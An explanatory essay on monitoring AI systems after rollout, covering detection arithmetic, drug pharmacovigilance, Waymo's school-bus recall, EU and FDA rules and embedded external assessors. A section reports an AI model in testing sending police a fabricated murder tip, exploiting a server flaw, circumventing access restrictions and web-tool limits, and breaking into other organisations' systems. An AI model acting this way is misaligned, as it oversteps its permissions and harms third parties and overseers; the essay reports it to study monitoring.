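Some harms are too rare for any affordable pilot to measure reliably, however careful it is. If the office assistant harms 1 user in 10,000 each month, a pilot of 1,000 people for three months has only a 26% chance of including a single case. A rollout to 500,000 people will include about 50 cases every month. The rollout is therefore the first real chance to measure this harm, though only after users have suffered it.

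### What reports, audits and screening would find

Suppose staff report 5% of those 50 harms, about the share of drug side effects that doctors report. Two or three reports will arrive each month, the first after about 12 days on average, so the managers will soon learn that the harm exists. But if they divide the reports by the number of users, they will get a rate of 1 in 200,000, a twentieth of the true rate.

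A random audit avoids that error but takes much longer. If experts examine the work of 2,000 randomly chosen users each month and miss nothing, they will find about one case every five months, and the assistant will harm 250 people in that time. After a year they might have found two cases, which would be consistent with anywhere from 5 to 150 people harmed a month. Those 2,000 users ask about 430,000 questions a month, so the experts would have to check finished decisions rather than every answer.

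Automated screening can search every user's logs. At the pilot's rate of use, 500,000 people would ask about 108 million questions a month. If the software finds 80% of the harms and wrongly flags 1 question in 10,000, it will flag 40 real cases and about 10,800 false alarms. Reviewing every flag for two minutes would take about 360 hours a month, or the time of two or three people.

| Harm rate per user per month | People harmed each month | Cases reported (5%) | Cases found by auditing 2,000 users | Cases found by screening (80%) |
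|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5,000 | 250 | 20 | 4,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 25 | 2 | 400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4 |

Screening looks best in every row, but it works only for harms that leave a recognisable trace in the text, such as the number of a repealed regulation or another claimant's address. Reports work for harms that somebody notices and connects with the assistant, including strange ones that nobody thought to search for. If a harm goes unnoticed and leaves no pattern in the logs, such as a plausible but wrong reading of a family's circumstances, only an audit will find it, and only if it is fairly common, so a rare harm of this kind may never be found.

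### How many people suffer before someone acts

If managers act when the fifth report arrives, and staff report 5% of harms, the assistant will have harmed about 5 / 0.05 = 100 people by then. This number doesn't depend on the size of the rollout, although the fifth report takes two months on average with 500,000 users and 20 months with 50,000.

The size of the rollout matters after that, while the organisation investigates and switches the assistant off. The total is roughly

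people harmed ≈ k / s + N × h × d

where k is the number of reports that triggers action, s is the share of harms reported, N is the number of users, h is the monthly harm rate and d is the delay in months. With a delay of half a month, the harm that affects 1 user in 10,000 reaches 100 + 25 = 125 people. A harm that affects 1 in 100 reaches 100 + 2,500 = 2,600. For rare harms, the organisation gains most by getting people to report more of them. For common ones, it gains most by acting faster.

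### The parts of a working system

Reporting a problem should take a few seconds. A button in the assistant can attach the question, the answer and the model version, so the official only has to say what went wrong. Claimants, appeal tribunals and colleagues also need a way to report problems, since they may see damage the official never hears about.

The number of reports means little without the number of uses they came from. If reports double while use triples, the number of reports per use has fallen by a third. Counting uses separately for each office, task and model version also helps locate a fault. If 30 of 40 reports concern a new version that has handled 10% of the uses, that version produces 27 times as many reports per use as the others.

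Audits help to interpret the reports. If an audit finds a certain error in 1 of 1,000 decisions but staff report it in only 1 of 20,000, they are reporting about 5% of cases. The organisation can then multiply the number of later reports by 20 to estimate how often the error occurs, and repeat the audit occasionally in case people have stopped reporting.

Screening logs exposes private information. In the example above, reviewers would read about 10,800 harmless exchanges every month, many containing claimants' medical or financial details. Officials who think their managers are reading the logs may also stop asking the assistant about things they don't understand, or turn to a private chatbot that nobody monitors. The organisation can limit both problems by showing reviewers only the flagged passage, keeping the reviewers separate from line management and deleting the logs after a fixed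 period. But deleting logs early destroys evidence about harms that take a year to appear.

To detect harms that look like ordinary bad outcomes, the organisation needs a baseline rate. A rollout includes more than enough people to detect a rise from 2.0% to 2.5%, but soon everyone has the assistant, leaving no comparison group. Managers therefore have to record the rate beforehand and, if possible, let some offices start later.

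The managers also need thresholds for action. Suppose reports of one kind of error normally average 2.5 a month, and the managers investigate whenever a month brings seven or more. Chance alone will trigger an investigation about once in six years. But if an update doubles the harm, reports will take about four months to reach the threshold, and the update will harm about 200 extra people in that time. A threshold of five would shorten the wait to under two months but cause a false alarm about every nine months.

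Finally, someone must have the authority to roll the system back, and the previous version must still be available. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic model within days because it still had the previous version. A customer may not have that option if the vendor has retired the old one. In their review of clinical AI, El Arab and colleagues found that hospitals could act on monitoring more easily when they had tied it to a procedure for correcting problems. They don't present this as a tested standard, because the little evidence they found from live use comes mainly from radiology in wealthy countries.

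### What drug safety can teach

Drug regulators have monitored products after release for more than half a century. In August 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In the trials before licensing, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a dangerous bowel blockage, compared with 1 of about 4,600 given a placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain.

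By July 1999 doctors and parents had sent 15 reports of intussusception to the national reporting system, after about 1.5 million doses. These reports were enough for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to recommend suspending the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Establishing that the vaccine was the cause required a comparison group. A study of 429 infants with intussusception and 1,763 without it found that the risk was about 20 times as high in the two weeks after the first dose. Later estimates put the extra risk at around 1 in 10,000 infants.

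Regulators can also look for signals without knowing how many people took a drug. They take the share of a drug's reports that concern a certain reaction and divide it by the corresponding share for other drugs. If 8% of reports about one AI office assistant concerned outdated law, compared with 2% for other assistants, the ratio would be 4. A common rule of thumb is to look closer when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases and the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

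El Arab and colleagues discuss an equivalent for medical AI, called "algorithmovigilance", but the analogy with drugs fails in several ways. A drug's chemistry stays the same, whereas a vendor may change a model every few weeks, so old reports may describe a product that no longer exists. Several assistants may also run on the same model and share its faults, in which case the ratio of their reports would stay near 1 however serious the fault was.

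A prescription shows who was given which drug, but nobody keeps such a record when an official copies a paragraph from the assistant into a letter and a colleague then uses that letter as a template. A claimant who receives a letter based on that template doesn't know that an AI system was involved, and so can't report it.

Causation is also harder to establish than it is with drugs. A doctor can stop a drug and see whether the rash clears. When a family loses its housing support, the assistant's answer, the official's decision and the family's missing paperwork may all have contributed. AI investigators have the advantage of being able to put the same question to the same model a hundred times. But they can do this only if someone kept both the question and the model, and it tests only the answer, not what the official did with it.

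### Waymo and the school buses

In 2025 Waymo's driverless taxis had a fault that crash statistics did not reveal. Drivers in the US must normally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, says that in some circumstances a car stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on while the lights were still flashing.

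The fault came to light when WXIA, an Atlanta television station, broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus. Michigan Public (2025) reported that NHTSA opened its investigation in October because of a media report. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* dates the incident to 22 September. The incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check the cameras on its own buses. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*, the district found 20 cases going back to the first week of classes in August. Evidence of the fault had existed for a month before the broadcast, but nobody had looked for it. Waymo's cars also carry cameras, so the company might have found the fault sooner by searching its own logs.

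Waymo updated the software by 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses and declined the Texas authorities' request to suspend service near schools. In December, Waymo filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles. But the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, lists further incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026, and Education Week (2026) put Austin's total at 23 by then.

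Austin's cameras recorded about one violation per school week before December, and three in the roughly five school weeks that followed. The update may have helped, but chance could explain the difference. Judging Waymo's claim about human drivers would also require knowing how often its cars met a stopped school bus and how often people drive past one, but the reports give only the number of violations.

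Waymo's record on crashes looks much better. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quoted the company as saying that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. By September 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles, with far fewer injury crashes than the company would expect of human drivers. That is good evidence about injuries, but only just enough to draw any conclusion about deaths.

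Both findings can be true, because a car can be safer than a human driver overall and still do something dangerous near schools. Waymo said in December that no injuries had been reported in connection with the fault. But 20 passes without an injury would still be compatible with a 14% chance of injury on each pass, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

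On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented witness account of a real unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The company's instructions prohibited purchases, logins, destructive submissions and typing in personal data, but they contained no general ban on sending in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

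Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) says that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police learned of it only when the company told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police website had marked the tip as spam, so no detective had seen it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

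The false tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal in the cases it has found so far. It has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

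These actions happened in testing and internal use, not among customers, but they are still a useful test of log screening because Anthropic had the complete logs and strong reasons to search them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three cases of Claude breaking into other organisations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while assembling files for an outside evaluator, and found a fourth break-in.

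Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic published that result on 9 September, 19 days before it found the false tip. The search may not have covered the tip, or Claude may have rated it less serious than a break-in, as Anthropic does. Either way, a search for one kind of misconduct gives little assurance about other kinds. This search also raised fewer privacy problems than reading half a million officials' conversations would, because it covered mostly tests and training.

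### What the law requires

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, including, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or certain other serious incidents, such as major disruption of critical infrastructure.

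The deadlines start when somebody becomes aware of the incident, so they don't shorten the time before that. Anthropic would have met a 15-day deadline because it told the police nine days after finding the tip, and the 72 days before it found the tip would not have counted. A provider must also establish at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident. This is feasible for a leaked file but hard when the only sign of harm is a higher rate of failed claims.

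The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act made its dates of application confusing. In the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), both articles keep the general start date of 2 August 2026. However, the rules that define a high-risk system apply only from 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the two duties as already applicable to regulated products, which seems inconsistent with the later start date for the definition.

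An assistant that drafts housing decisions in an EU country would probably fall under the December 2027 date. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes. The European Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026, but the amendments replaced it with guidance due by September 2027.

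American rules for medical devices are older and already in force. A manufacturer has 30 days to tell the FDA that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. The FDA publishes these reports but warns against using them to calculate how often incidents happen, because many go unreported and nobody knows how often people use each device. It can also order manufacturers of some devices to study them after they go on sale. It lets manufacturers of AI devices get planned updates approved in advance, which partly solves the problem of changing products. Much of the AI in hospitals, including most software that only drafts notes, doesn't legally count as a device, so these rules don't apply to it.

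### Outside assessors inside the companies

Laws of this kind depend on what companies find and disclose about themselves. In late 2026 the two leading American developers began to let outsiders check. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

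Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. But a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Under earlier terms, Anthropic could have vetoed a METR review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted nothing, but that review relied entirely on a report Anthropic had written.

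OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their work as a pilot. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to examine some of OpenAI's alignment tests and a handful of models. OpenAI decides on any request for more, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

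Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot with six people, which will also look at how models behave when OpenAI's own staff use them. Apollo had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough, partly because risk also depends on whether a company's monitoring covers every place where it uses the model. Anthropic's overlooked transcripts, which it discovered while preparing files for METR, support this argument.

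Such assessors could check a developer's denominators and measure how much its screening misses, which outsiders have rarely been able to do. They are much less likely to find out what happened to a family after an official relied on a wrong answer, because the public service holds that information.

### Does monitoring make pilots unnecessary?

If monitoring worked well, an organisation might reasonably skip the pilot. A rollout quickly produces far more use than a pilot, it includes the reluctant offices, and people start to benefit at once. This argument is convincing for clumsy letters. If 1 user in 100 is affected each month and the organisation takes half a month to respond, 2,600 people will receive a letter that costs £30 to correct, for a total of £78,000. Running a pilot to avoid that cost would make little sense if it delayed savings of £50 million.

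The argument fails when nobody can undo the harm. If the same fault led to wrongful evictions, 2,600 families would be evicted before the assistant was switched off, at a cost of £130 million on the earlier figure of £50,000 each. The same fault in a three-month pilot of 1,000 users would lead to about 30 wrongful evictions, and reviewers could prevent most of them by checking each decision before it went out. If every claimant's file leaked, even detecting the leak instantly would be too late to prevent the harm.

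Monitoring also fails when the organisation can't withdraw the system quickly. Waymo owns all its taxis and could update them within weeks, though Austin's cameras still recorded violations afterwards. A public service that has left posts unfilled and closed its old case system may need six months before it can work without the assistant again. In that time, even the harm that affects 1 user in 10,000 a month would reach 300 more people, after the 100 it had harmed before the fifth report.
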